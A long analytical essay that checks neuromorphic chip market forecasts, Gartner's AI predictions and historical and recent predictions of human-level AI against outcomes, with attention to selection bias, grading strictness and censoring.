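Forecasts of neuromorphic chip sales are worth checking because scientists cite them as evidence that the field is promising. Kudithipudi and colleagues, for example, give $556.6 million by 2026 and cite an article by Mehonic and Kenyon. In the 2021 preprint of that article, Mehonic and Kenyon give a different forecast, $366 million in 2025, and treat it with caution. The $556.6 million figure may come from the market research firm MarketsandMarkets, which published a forecast within about 1% of it.

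MarketsandMarkets has published at least three forecasts, so its earlier forecasts can be compared with its later estimates. The table combines its *Neuromorphic Computing Market Worth 272.9 Million USD by 2022* (2016), *Neuromorphic Computing Market worth $550,593 thousand by 2026* (2021) and a newer report, *Neuromorphic Computing Market*.

| Starting size | Forecast | Yearly growth | The firm's later estimates |
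|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million in 2016 | $272.9 million by 2022 | 86% | $22.7 million in 2021; $20.9 million in 2023 |
| $22.7 million in 2021 | $550.6 million by 2026 | 89% | $28.5 million in 2024 |
| $28.5 million in 2024 | $1,325 million by 2030 | 90% | Not yet due |

The first forecast was about twelve times too high. For the second to come true, the market would have to grow nineteenfold between 2024 and 2026, but the firm's newest growth rate implies only about $103 million in 2026. On these figures, the market grew by about 20% a year from 2016 to 2024, while each new forecast predicted growth of nearly 90% a year. The firm may have changed what it counts, but only a very large change would explain this gap. This is the clearest case of overoptimism in the record of neuromorphic chips, because the same firm published both the forecasts and the later market figures.

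Other firms disagree even about the current size of the neuromorphic market. For 2025, Global Info Research's *Global Neuromorphic AI Chips Market 2026* (2026) gives $121 million, IMARC Group's *Neuromorphic Chip Market Report* gives $4.0 billion, and Meticulous Research's *Neuromorphic Computing Market* (2026) gives $6.4 billion. Meticulous Research also counts software and services, which probably explains some of the difference.

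Estimates of the market's size differ so much that a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on which estimate is used to check it. MarketPublishers' *Global Neuromorphic Computing Market Size Study* put the market at $1.6 billion in 2016, about 240 times the MarketsandMarkets figure for that year, and forecast growth of more than 21% a year until 2025, which implies a market of about $8.9 billion. That is about 40% above Meticulous Research's estimate, a respectable result for a nine-year forecast, but at least 26 times Jon Peddie Research's estimate.

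Jon Peddie Research gives a fourfold range for the market's starting size, from $87 million to $340 million. At the firm's growth rate for the market, about 50% a year, sales take a little over three years to grow fourfold. This probably explains why the firm expects sales of $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion "by 2031–2034". A market that started at $340 million would get there in 2031, and one that started at $87 million would get there in 2034. If growth continued at 50% until 2035, sales would reach $5.0 billion from the low start and $19.6 billion from the high one, still a fourfold range after ten years.

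That assumes the growth rate is known exactly. If the market grows at 20% a year, as it did in the MarketsandMarkets figures, the low starting value leads to only $0.5 billion in 2035. The plausible range is then $0.5 billion to $19.6 billion, or about 36-fold, so a single 2035 figure given to the nearest hundred million would be almost meaningless.

Jon Peddie Research expects more than 100 million chips to sell in 2031 at an average of $9 to $12 each. Sales of 100 million would bring in $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Reaching $3.3 billion would take 275 million chips even at $12 each, which technically fits "more than 100 million" but is probably not what the firm meant.

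### Twelve predictions about AI

Gartner publishes a list of top predictions for IT organizations each October. The table lists eight predictions about AI from Gartner (2016), Gartner (2017) and Gartner's 2020 release. It also lists three others that Gartner announced in 2011, 2015 and 2024, and a sales forecast from Gartner (2024) for "AI PCs", which are computers with a built-in neural processing unit. These units do the arithmetic of ordinary neural networks and are not neuromorphic.

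| Made | Prediction, slightly shortened | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2011 | Customers manage 85% of their relationship with a company without interacting with a human | 2020 | Too vague |
| Gartner, 2015 | Machines author 20% of business content | 2018 | Too optimistic |
| Gartner, 2016 | 30% of web browsing sessions take place without a screen | 2020 | Too optimistic |
| Gartner, 2016 | Algorithms "positively alter" the behavior of over 1 billion workers | 2020 | Too vague |
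| Gartner, 2017 | AI creates 2.3 million jobs and eliminates 1.8 million | 2020 | Impossible to score |
| Gartner, 2017 | AI gets better at creating fake content than at detecting it | 2020 | Right, but already true |
| Gartner, 2017 | Over 50% of enterprises spend more on creating chatbots than on mobile apps | 2021 | Probably too optimistic |
| Gartner, 2017 | Demand for voice devices generates $3.5 billion | 2021 | Probably too pessimistic |
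| Gartner, 2020 | Employers record and analyze 75% of conversations at work | 2025 | Probably too optimistic |
| Gartner, 2020 | Customers pay freelance experts to resolve 75% of their customer service needs | 2025 | Wrong; underestimated AI |
| Gartner, 2024 | Companies abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial | End of 2025 | Probably right |
| Gartner, 2024 | AI PCs make up 43% of PC shipments, or 114 million | 2025 | Too optimistic |

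The jobs prediction is the hardest to check, although it sounds precise. Nobody counts how many jobs AI creates or eliminates, and doing so would require deciding whether AI was the reason a company hired an engineer or later closed a call center. In 2020, the pandemic eliminated far more jobs than the few million in the forecast, which would have obscured AI's effect even in a good estimate.

"Positively alter" has a similar problem. A phone that reminds a worker to leave for a meeting might count, in which case the prediction was already true when Gartner made it. Another prediction from 2017, which is not in the table, was that brands with early support for voice and image search would increase their online revenue 30% by 2021. American online sales grew by more than 30% in 2020 alone, because shops were closed. Gartner did not say what the increase should be compared with, so nearly any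 brand could have met the target without voice search.

Some of the predictions were wrong mainly about timing. Few companies had software write much of their content in 2018, but many did by 2024, after ChatGPT. The prediction that people would browse without a screen has proved less accurate. Smart speakers sold well, but their owners mostly used them for music, timers and the weather.

Gartner was too optimistic about what people would do with smart speakers, but it underestimated how many they would buy. It forecast $3.5 billion in demand for voice devices by 2021. By then, people were buying well over 100 million smart speakers a year. At that volume, $3.5 billion would mean an average price of less than $35.

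Gartner also underestimated AI in customer service. In 2020 it correctly saw that people were fed up with official help lines, but it expected them to pay human freelancers for help. Five years later, someone with a broken router was more likely to ask a chatbot, often for free.

Gartner's predictions of failure did well. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI trials before they went into regular use. That is well above the 30% that Gartner predicted, though it covers all AI rather than only generative AI. The forecast about fake content was also right. In 2020 the winning program in a contest run by Facebook correctly classified only about 65% of unfamiliar videos as real or fake. But Gartner said in its 2017 release that detection already lagged behind creation, so this prediction needed no foresight.

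The AI PC forecast is the easiest to check because Gartner counts the computers itself. In August 2025 it cut the forecast from 114 million to about 78 million, or 31% of shipments. The original was 47% too high, even though Gartner made it only 15 months before the end of the period it covered. The neuromorphic forecasts were much further off. Tens of millions of people did buy a computer with a chip for neural networks, though many probably did so to replace a slow computer.

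Of the nine predictions that can be scored, five were too optimistic, two underestimated AI or its products, and two were right. If the neuromorphic forecast is included, six of the eight misses were too optimistic. This suggests that Gartner tends to be too optimistic but does not establish it, because a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time, and several of the verdicts are only probable.

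### Quoted failures and the full list

People tend to quote predictions that were memorably wrong. The claim about 85% of customer relationships is a favorite, and the neuromorphic forecast is another natural choice, because GPUs went on to make Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world. Critics have every reason to repeat a bold forecast that failed, while few people write about one that missed by 5%. Vendors also have every reason to repeat a bold forecast while it might still come true. BrainChip's *Exploring the Future of Neuromorphic Computing at the Edge*, for example, opens with Gartner's digital wall as a reason to be interested in the company's products.

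The table also has a selection problem. It includes only predictions about AI, some of which were chosen because they are well known. Adding one more could change the result. For example, Gartner predicted in 2017 that by 2022 most people in rich countries would consume more false information than true. That is almost certainly wrong, since most of what people read in a day is mundane, such as train times and messages from relatives. If the prediction counts as an overestimate of AI-generated fakes, seven of nine misses were too optimistic, and the chance of a fair coin giving a result at least that lopsided falls from 14% to 9%.

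A fairer method is to score a whole list. Gartner's 2020 list of ten predictions does worse than the predictions in the table. Its predictions about the digital wall and freelance experts failed. So did its predictions that 30% of digital businesses would require DNA storage trials by 2024, and that large organizations would improve employee retention by more than 20% by turning offices into childcare centers. Most of the others are hard to check, such as the claim that customers would be the first humans to touch 20% of the world's products. None of the ten clearly came true. But Gartner made this list during the pandemic, when it was easy to mistake temporary changes for permanent ones, and its 2016 list has at least one clear success. That list predicted a blockchain business worth $10 billion by 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase easily passed that value in 2021.

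Scoring Gartner's predictions properly would require covering every list, along with the hundreds of smaller predictions in its other publications, and deciding beforehand how to judge vague wording. None of the releases from 2016, 2017 and 2020 reviews how earlier predictions turned out.

An independent website has scored Gartner's annual technology trends. Its page on *Advanced System Architecture*, a 2016 trend that combined neuromorphic computing, GPUs and another kind of specialized chip, says that neuromorphic computing "went nowhere" and "GPUs won decisively". The page gives the prediction 3 out of 5, even though it says that only the part about GPUs was right and that the change was already under way. The page on *Energy-Efficient Computing*, a 2025 trend, also gives 3 out of 5, although it says that the new kinds of chip remain in research. These are one person's scores, and a stricter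 reader could easily give both predictions a 1.

Gartner writes that something "will" happen, with a percentage and a year, but does not give the probability that the prediction will come true. Clients therefore cannot tell whether Gartner thinks a prediction is 90% or 20% likely, and anyone scoring the list cannot work out how many predictions should have come true. Gartner could reply that the lists are not meant as strict forecasts. Plummer described the 2016 predictions as "a provocative look at what might happen", and a provocative idea can be useful to an executive even if it is unlikely. This defense would be stronger if the predictions used "might" instead of "will".

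### Predictions still open

Several of Gartner's predictions about AI are not yet due, or only just:

- **2026:** the volume of traditional web searches falls by 25% as people turn to chatbots. Gartner made this prediction in February 2024.
- **End of 2027:** companies cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects.
- **2028:** AI agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024, according to Gartner.
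- **2028:** more than 40% of leading enterprises use hybrid computing, which mixes several kinds of chip, in critical work, up from 8%, as the tracker's page on *AI Supercomputing Platforms* reports.
- **2029:** 70% of large organizations use hybrid AI supercomputing platforms, up from less than 10% in 2025, according to Gartner's *The Future of Computing* (2025).
- **2030:** 80% of people deal with smart robots every day, up from less than 10% in 2024.
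- **2030:** technologies such as brain-machine interfaces enhance 30% of knowledge workers, up from less than 1% in 2024.

The prediction about cancelled projects seems the most likely to come true, since companies have been scrapping AI trials at about that rate. The one about work decisions may never be tested, because nobody knows how many decisions office workers make in a day, and an agent that sorts e-mail could make thousands. The two predictions about hybrid computing may overlap, but they cover different groups of companies and use different names for the technology. A company that rents a few neuromorphic chips for an experiment might count towards either.

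The boldest prediction is that the use of brain-machine interfaces will grow from fewer than one in a hundred office workers in 2024 to almost one in three within six years. The wording, "technologies such as" these interfaces, could also cover other technologies, much like the wording of the digital wall prediction about neuromorphic computing.

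## Published predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Gartner's charts give only "more than ten years" for artificial general intelligence, also called human-level AI, but individual scientists and writers have made more specific predictions. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool roughly 30% of questioners in a short typed conversation, which did not happen until the 2020s. Others have predicted dates for human-level AI itself.

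### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where he worked. He told readers they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

The perceptron's light sensors connected at random to a layer of "association" units. Some of these units pushed the machine towards answering "1" and others towards "0". When an experimenter showed it a square and forced the answer "1", the active units on the "1" side grew stronger. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the machine would usually answer "1" again. Rosenblatt calculated that after practice on 100 squares and 100 circles, a machine with 100 units on each side would be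 right 92% of the time about shapes it had seen and 85% of the time about new ones. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer supported the theory.

These figures were impressive for 1958, but they depended on a person supplying the right answers. Rosenblatt admitted later in the same article that his version at the time could not form categories by itself. Without a person's help, it drifted towards giving the same answer to everything.

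The New York Times reported in July 1958 that the Navy, which was funding some of the work on the perceptron, expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy also expected a perceptron that could read and write to be ready in about a year. Rosenblatt's team had the Mark I Perceptron working by 1960. It could tell simple shapes and letters apart, but it could not read. Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher correcting the machine after it mistook George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

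Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt as claiming that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line". The earlier New York Times version was a reporter's paraphrase and included the words "in principle", which were later dropped. A claim about what is possible in principle gives no date, so it is hardly a forecast.

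Rosenblatt also expected perceptrons to recognize speech, human profiles and types of aircraft. Neural networks now do all of these, about half a century later than readers in 1958 had reason to expect. They first needed GPUs and the large supply of examples on the internet. Dismissing neural networks because of the 1958 publicity would have seemed sensible until about 2012, and clearly mistaken after that.

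### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, set a deadline for their predictions. On November 14, 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that four things would happen within ten years, by November 1967. He and Newell published the speech as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

| Prediction, slightly shortened | Outcome |
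|---|---|
| A computer is the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 30 years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 29 to 59 years late |
| A computer writes music that critics find to have considerable aesthetic value | Too vague to date |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | Wrong |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best chess program of 1967 played like an average amateur, so it would not have won the title even if the rules had let it compete. The prediction's clause about the rules could still technically make it correct, since the world championship is only open to people.

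When a computer first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. If that is too obscure, or if it matters that a person had already thought of the conjecture, the wait was longer. In 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a clearly important problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward.

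Simon's prediction about music is the only one that may have been nearly true when he made it. He said in the speech that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. It is unclear how far "interesting" falls short of the "considerable aesthetic value" he predicted.

Later accounts of the speech contain small errors that can affect how its predictions are judged. The extract in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) ends the fourth prediction at "qualitative statements" and leaves out that the statements had to be about computer programs. Without that condition, the prediction comes true almost by default, because many psychological theories are qualitative statements of some kind. A recollection in Chessprogramming's *Herbert Simon* misdates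 the speech to 1956, which changes when the predictions were due, and wrongly describes it as an inaugural address by the society's president.

### Minsky, Simon and Good

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the early predictions to their original sources. He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether the field's past overoptimism was a reason to discount newer forecasts. He concluded that the overoptimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

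In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, had promised a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, and wrote that it could roam the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

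Minsky objected as soon as he saw the article, when the forecast still had years to come true, which makes his denial more believable than if he had waited until it failed. His later account of what he thought in 1970 has weaker support. He said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981.

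Minsky's undisputed forecasts were also optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that forecast was due in 1997, about 20 years later than the one in the disputed quotation, and it still failed.

Muehlhauser is less convincing about Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage concerns which jobs it makes economic sense to give to a machine. A surgeon who types faster than the secretary may still leave the typing to the secretary. Simon could consistently believe that machines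 would be able to do every job by 1980 and that people would still do some of them. The passage shows that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but it barely qualifies his claim about what machines would be able to do.

The mathematician I. J. Good published several estimates, which changed over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive growth in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date moved 16 years later. That revision was in the right direction, but his 1970 range still ended in 2004 without such a machine.

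Early AI researchers were optimistic partly because many of them thought that great chess playing contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to mastering everything else. Deep Blue mastered chess but could do nothing else, so human-level AI would not have followed even if Simon and Newell had been right about when this would happen.

### The people who gave no dates

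Many experts were more cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He called research on imitating the brain's nerve cells important but did not expect spectacular results from it "within the next decade or two". His forecast was right, and if anything too optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

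Shannon and Pierce were better guides to the next few decades than Simon or Minsky, but they named no year for human-level AI, so neither would appear in a list of dated predictions. Muehlhauser suspects that skeptics had less reason to write about the subject, and notes that the vast majority of early papers in the field do not discuss how fast it would progress. A list of published dates therefore mostly shows what optimists thought. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, guessed that predictions people volunteer are less than a decade earlier than those they give in surveys, and that choosing forecasters from groups already optimistic about AI brings the median forward by around two decades. These guesses are about as large as the overoptimism that many critics want to explain.

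Optimism about human-level AI faded in the 1970s, and the boom of the early 1980s did not really revive it. Companies were excited instead about expert systems, which did one narrow job, sometimes well. One of them saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all of them extrapolations from the growth of computer power. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn that expectations were too high. The crash that followed is good evidence that investors overestimated expert systems, but not much evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was publishing them.

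### Armstrong and Sotala's database

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had built the database by searching the literature back to 1950.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He also included dates for machines somewhat below or above human level without adjusting them. He had to interpret ambiguous wording such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline 30 years away or a range with its midpoint 15 years away, so his interpretation could halve the number of years in the forecast.

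The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which accounted for 34 of the 95. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) chose this range. They found that the predictions of experts and non-experts, and the 15 predictions that had already failed, all looked almost identical, and concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

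Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why experts might do badly. People get better at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no feedback for most of a career. The two also separated problems that need hard work from problems that need new ideas. A manager can estimate how long a video game will take to make, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Armstrong and Sotala objected to forecasts that human-level AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power, because such forecasts assume that no new ideas are needed. This is a fair objection, though computing power turned out to matter a great deal. The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 relied largely on ideas from the 1980s and on much faster chips.

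The database also let them test a popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

### The wrong column

The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. A column called "expert authority" recorded how the forecaster had reached the prediction. In that column, 62 predictions had the label, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

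The label apparently meant that a prediction rested only on an expert's intuition. An AI researcher who gave reasons, such as Marcus Hutter, therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated an expert's opinion, such as Brad Darrach of Life magazine, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups, so it isn't surprising that the groups agreed.

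Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters using better labels. In the table, "AGI" refers to researchers who work on artificial general intelligence, and "AI" to other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 54% | 8% |
| AI | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it would arrive in 10 to 25 years. This may be because optimists are drawn to the subject, although people working on AGI might also have known more about it. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

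The preference for dates about 20 years away still holds, but it is weaker. The original paper found 36% of predictions in a ten-year window, while the new table has the same share in a 15-year window, from 10 to 25 years away. Among AI researchers the preference is modest. Of these researchers, 27% chose a date in that window, compared with about 15% if the 77% who gave a date within 75 years had spread their answers evenly. The findings about disagreement between forecasters and about life expectancy also still hold, because neither depends on who was an expert.

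The popular version of the finding is that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Anyone who predicted this in 1960 was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2010 could still be right. A 2011 prediction that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away puts its arrival between 2027 and 2036. Several well-known forecasters now think that range is about right, or even too late.

The database is also a poor sample of opinion over time. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version containing 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups. Five came from early AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, so they were easy for the database's compilers to find. People from another part of the field might have found forecasts with a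 different typical horizon.

### Failures that had to happen

Even in a perfect list of past predictions, every prediction that has come due would be a failure, because human-level AI has not arrived yet. Suppose that ten people predict it for 1970, 1980, 1990 and so on up to 2060, and that it has not arrived by the end of 2026. The six predictions that have come due have all failed, while the other four could still prove right or too pessimistic.

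The next table shows the final score for the same ten predictions under three assumptions about when human-level AI arrives. The error is again the actual year minus the predicted year.

| Arrival | Predicted too early | Predicted too late | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 | 4 | +12 years |
| 2035 | 7 | 3 | +20 years |
| 2065 | 10 | 0 | +50 years |

If human-level AI arrives in 2027, the predictions in this group will have split almost evenly between too early and too late, roughly as unbiased forecasts would. If it arrives in 2065, all of them will have been too optimistic. Counting failures at the end of 2026 can't distinguish these cases, because all six predictions due by then have failed in both.

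The failures also aren't independent. Armstrong and Sotala's data include 15 failed predictions. If these had been about 15 unrelated inventions, each with an even chance of arriving by its predicted date, the chance of all 15 failing would have been 1 in 32,768, and the forecasters would obviously have been overoptimistic. But the predictions were all about the same invention, so they all fail together if it arrives after the latest of the 15 dates. If it had an even chance of arriving by that date, there was also an even chance that all 15 would fail. The 15 failures can therefore be about as weak evidence of overoptimism as a single failure.

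The size of the errors is better evidence. In 1960 Simon predicted human-level AI within 20 years, and 66 have passed. An error that large is hard to attribute to bad luck, especially since Minsky and Good made similar errors, apparently for similar reasons. Predictions of smaller steps that have since happened are also evidence. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. These cases are good evidence that a handful of prominent scientists were overoptimistic around 1960, but they don't show that people who gave dates in 2010 or 2026 made the same mistake.

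Censoring also hides pessimists' errors. A 1960 forecast that human-level AI was 500 years away, however poor the estimate, can't be proved wrong before 2460 unless human-level AI arrives. If it does, every prediction of "never" will fail at once, and the record of past forecasts will look much more balanced.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Grading a forecaster who made many predictions about different things, all of which have come due, avoids most of this problem. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade them. For 2019, 34 volunteers made more than 3,000 judgments of 105 predictions.

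Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes this as pretty good for a ten-year forecast. Volunteers judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be strongly wrong. He made both sets at the same time and with the same method, so the most natural explanation is that predicting 20 years ahead is much harder than predicting ten.

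The grades depend heavily on how strict the grader is. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 as 86% correct. One reader, who accepted a prediction only if every part of it was right, counted 10% to 20% as correct. Many of the predictions had several parts, which makes them much less likely to pass strict grading. A prediction with three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, has only a 34% chance of being entirely right. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, another reader pointed out that charitable graders will accept vague predictions that others reject.

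Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019 shows why forecasts are hard to grade. Genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, were fashionable at the time but have stayed a niche technique, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong. However, neural networks were out of favor in 1999 and widely used by 2019, so that half of the prediction was one of the better technology forecasts of the decade.

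One commenter on the 2009 results thought that Kurzweil consistently expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. If so, an overall percentage hides the most useful part of the record. Comparing Kurzweil with other futurists is difficult for the same reason that grading him is. The programmer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3%. Kurzweil looks excellent by comparison, but Luu might not have given Kurzweil 50%.

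Kurzweil's best-known prediction, still unresolved, is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He has kept to that date consistently. Critics treated it as wildly optimistic for years, but it may prove too late. Chatbots can already fool people in short conversations, so the argument is now mostly about how long and demanding the test should be.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Many people now expect human-level AI in much less than 20 years. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. In an older interview with Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

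Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its model. Systems that can persistently try ideas from many fields and check the results could therefore improve AI quickly, and the improved systems would do the next round of research. He says this has begun, citing Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

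Researchers in the 1950s took skill at chess as a sign that other intellectual abilities would follow, and forecasters could be making the same mistake with mathematics. Patel's argument is stronger than theirs, because Patel gives a reason why skill at mathematics should carry over to AI research in particular, and the systems already write software and hold conversations. But that reason depends on how easily AI research can be checked. A computer can verify a finished proof cheaply, whereas finding out whether an idea that improves a small model also works in a large one can take months and a great deal of money.

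Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, which is a good reply if AI research mostly consists of well-defined problems. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress the essay describes. Patel answers that he has argued for a year and a half that the models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. He forecasts that automated AI research will remove such limits. The reader's experience doesn't contradict this forecast, which implies that most people would see little warning.

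Some other forecasters are more confident, and some are less. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a median date of 2040.

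Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software is enough to accelerate AI progress. Kokotajlo expects AI systems that do research to improve AI so fast that progress accelerates even with existing chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long chain of improvements is weak. He puts the chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at up to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

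Even Erdil appears to have moved his forecast closer. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. A title is not a forecast, and this one covered two people, but 2040 is only 14 years away. None of these dates falls in the range of 16 to 25 years that was so popular in Armstrong and Sotala's database, so a habit of saying "about 20 years" doesn't explain them. Like the predictions in the database, however, they come from a selected group. These are people with strong views whom a podcast host found interesting enough to invite, and someone who expects little to happen is unlikely to be given a three-hour interview.

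The forecasts also describe different events. AI could surpass the best experts in every field and still take years to automate the economy, because companies would have to build robots and reorganize their work. Someone could therefore accept both Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo over 2029 is more direct, because they gave probabilities for the same event. Kokotajlo gave it at least two and a half times the probability that Erdil did, and Erdil gave at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did to it not happening. Either result would favor one of them, but not by enough to settle who is the better forecaster.

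## Expert panels and surveys of researchers

Most people who publish a date for human-level AI volunteer it, and optimists seem to do so more often. A survey also reaches people who would never have written about the subject. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years and the other 80 expect it later. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second publish a date, 10 of the 14 published dates will fall within 20 years. A reader of those forecasts would conclude that about 70% of the field held a view that only 20% held.

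A survey should reduce the bias that comes from people choosing whether to publish their forecasts, but it cannot remove every bias. Optimists about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, and people who find the question silly may not reply.

### Michie's poll of 1972

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives their answers on when AI would reach the level of a human adult:

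| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 26 | After 2022 |

The median answer was 50 years. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that this is longer than the 30 to 40 years that respondents gave in most later surveys. The survey has 63 answers, while the database that Armstrong and Sotala used has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The early field's reputation for wild optimism is therefore based on a few famous people, and their colleagues seem to have been much more cautious by 1972.

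They were still somewhat too optimistic. Taken literally, 37 of the 63 answers had failed by the end of 2026. The options were coarse, and Grace notes that someone who meant 35 years might have rounded up to 50, so the true median may have been earlier than 2022. But the errors are much smaller than Simon's or Minsky's. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, an answer of 50 years will have been eight years too early.

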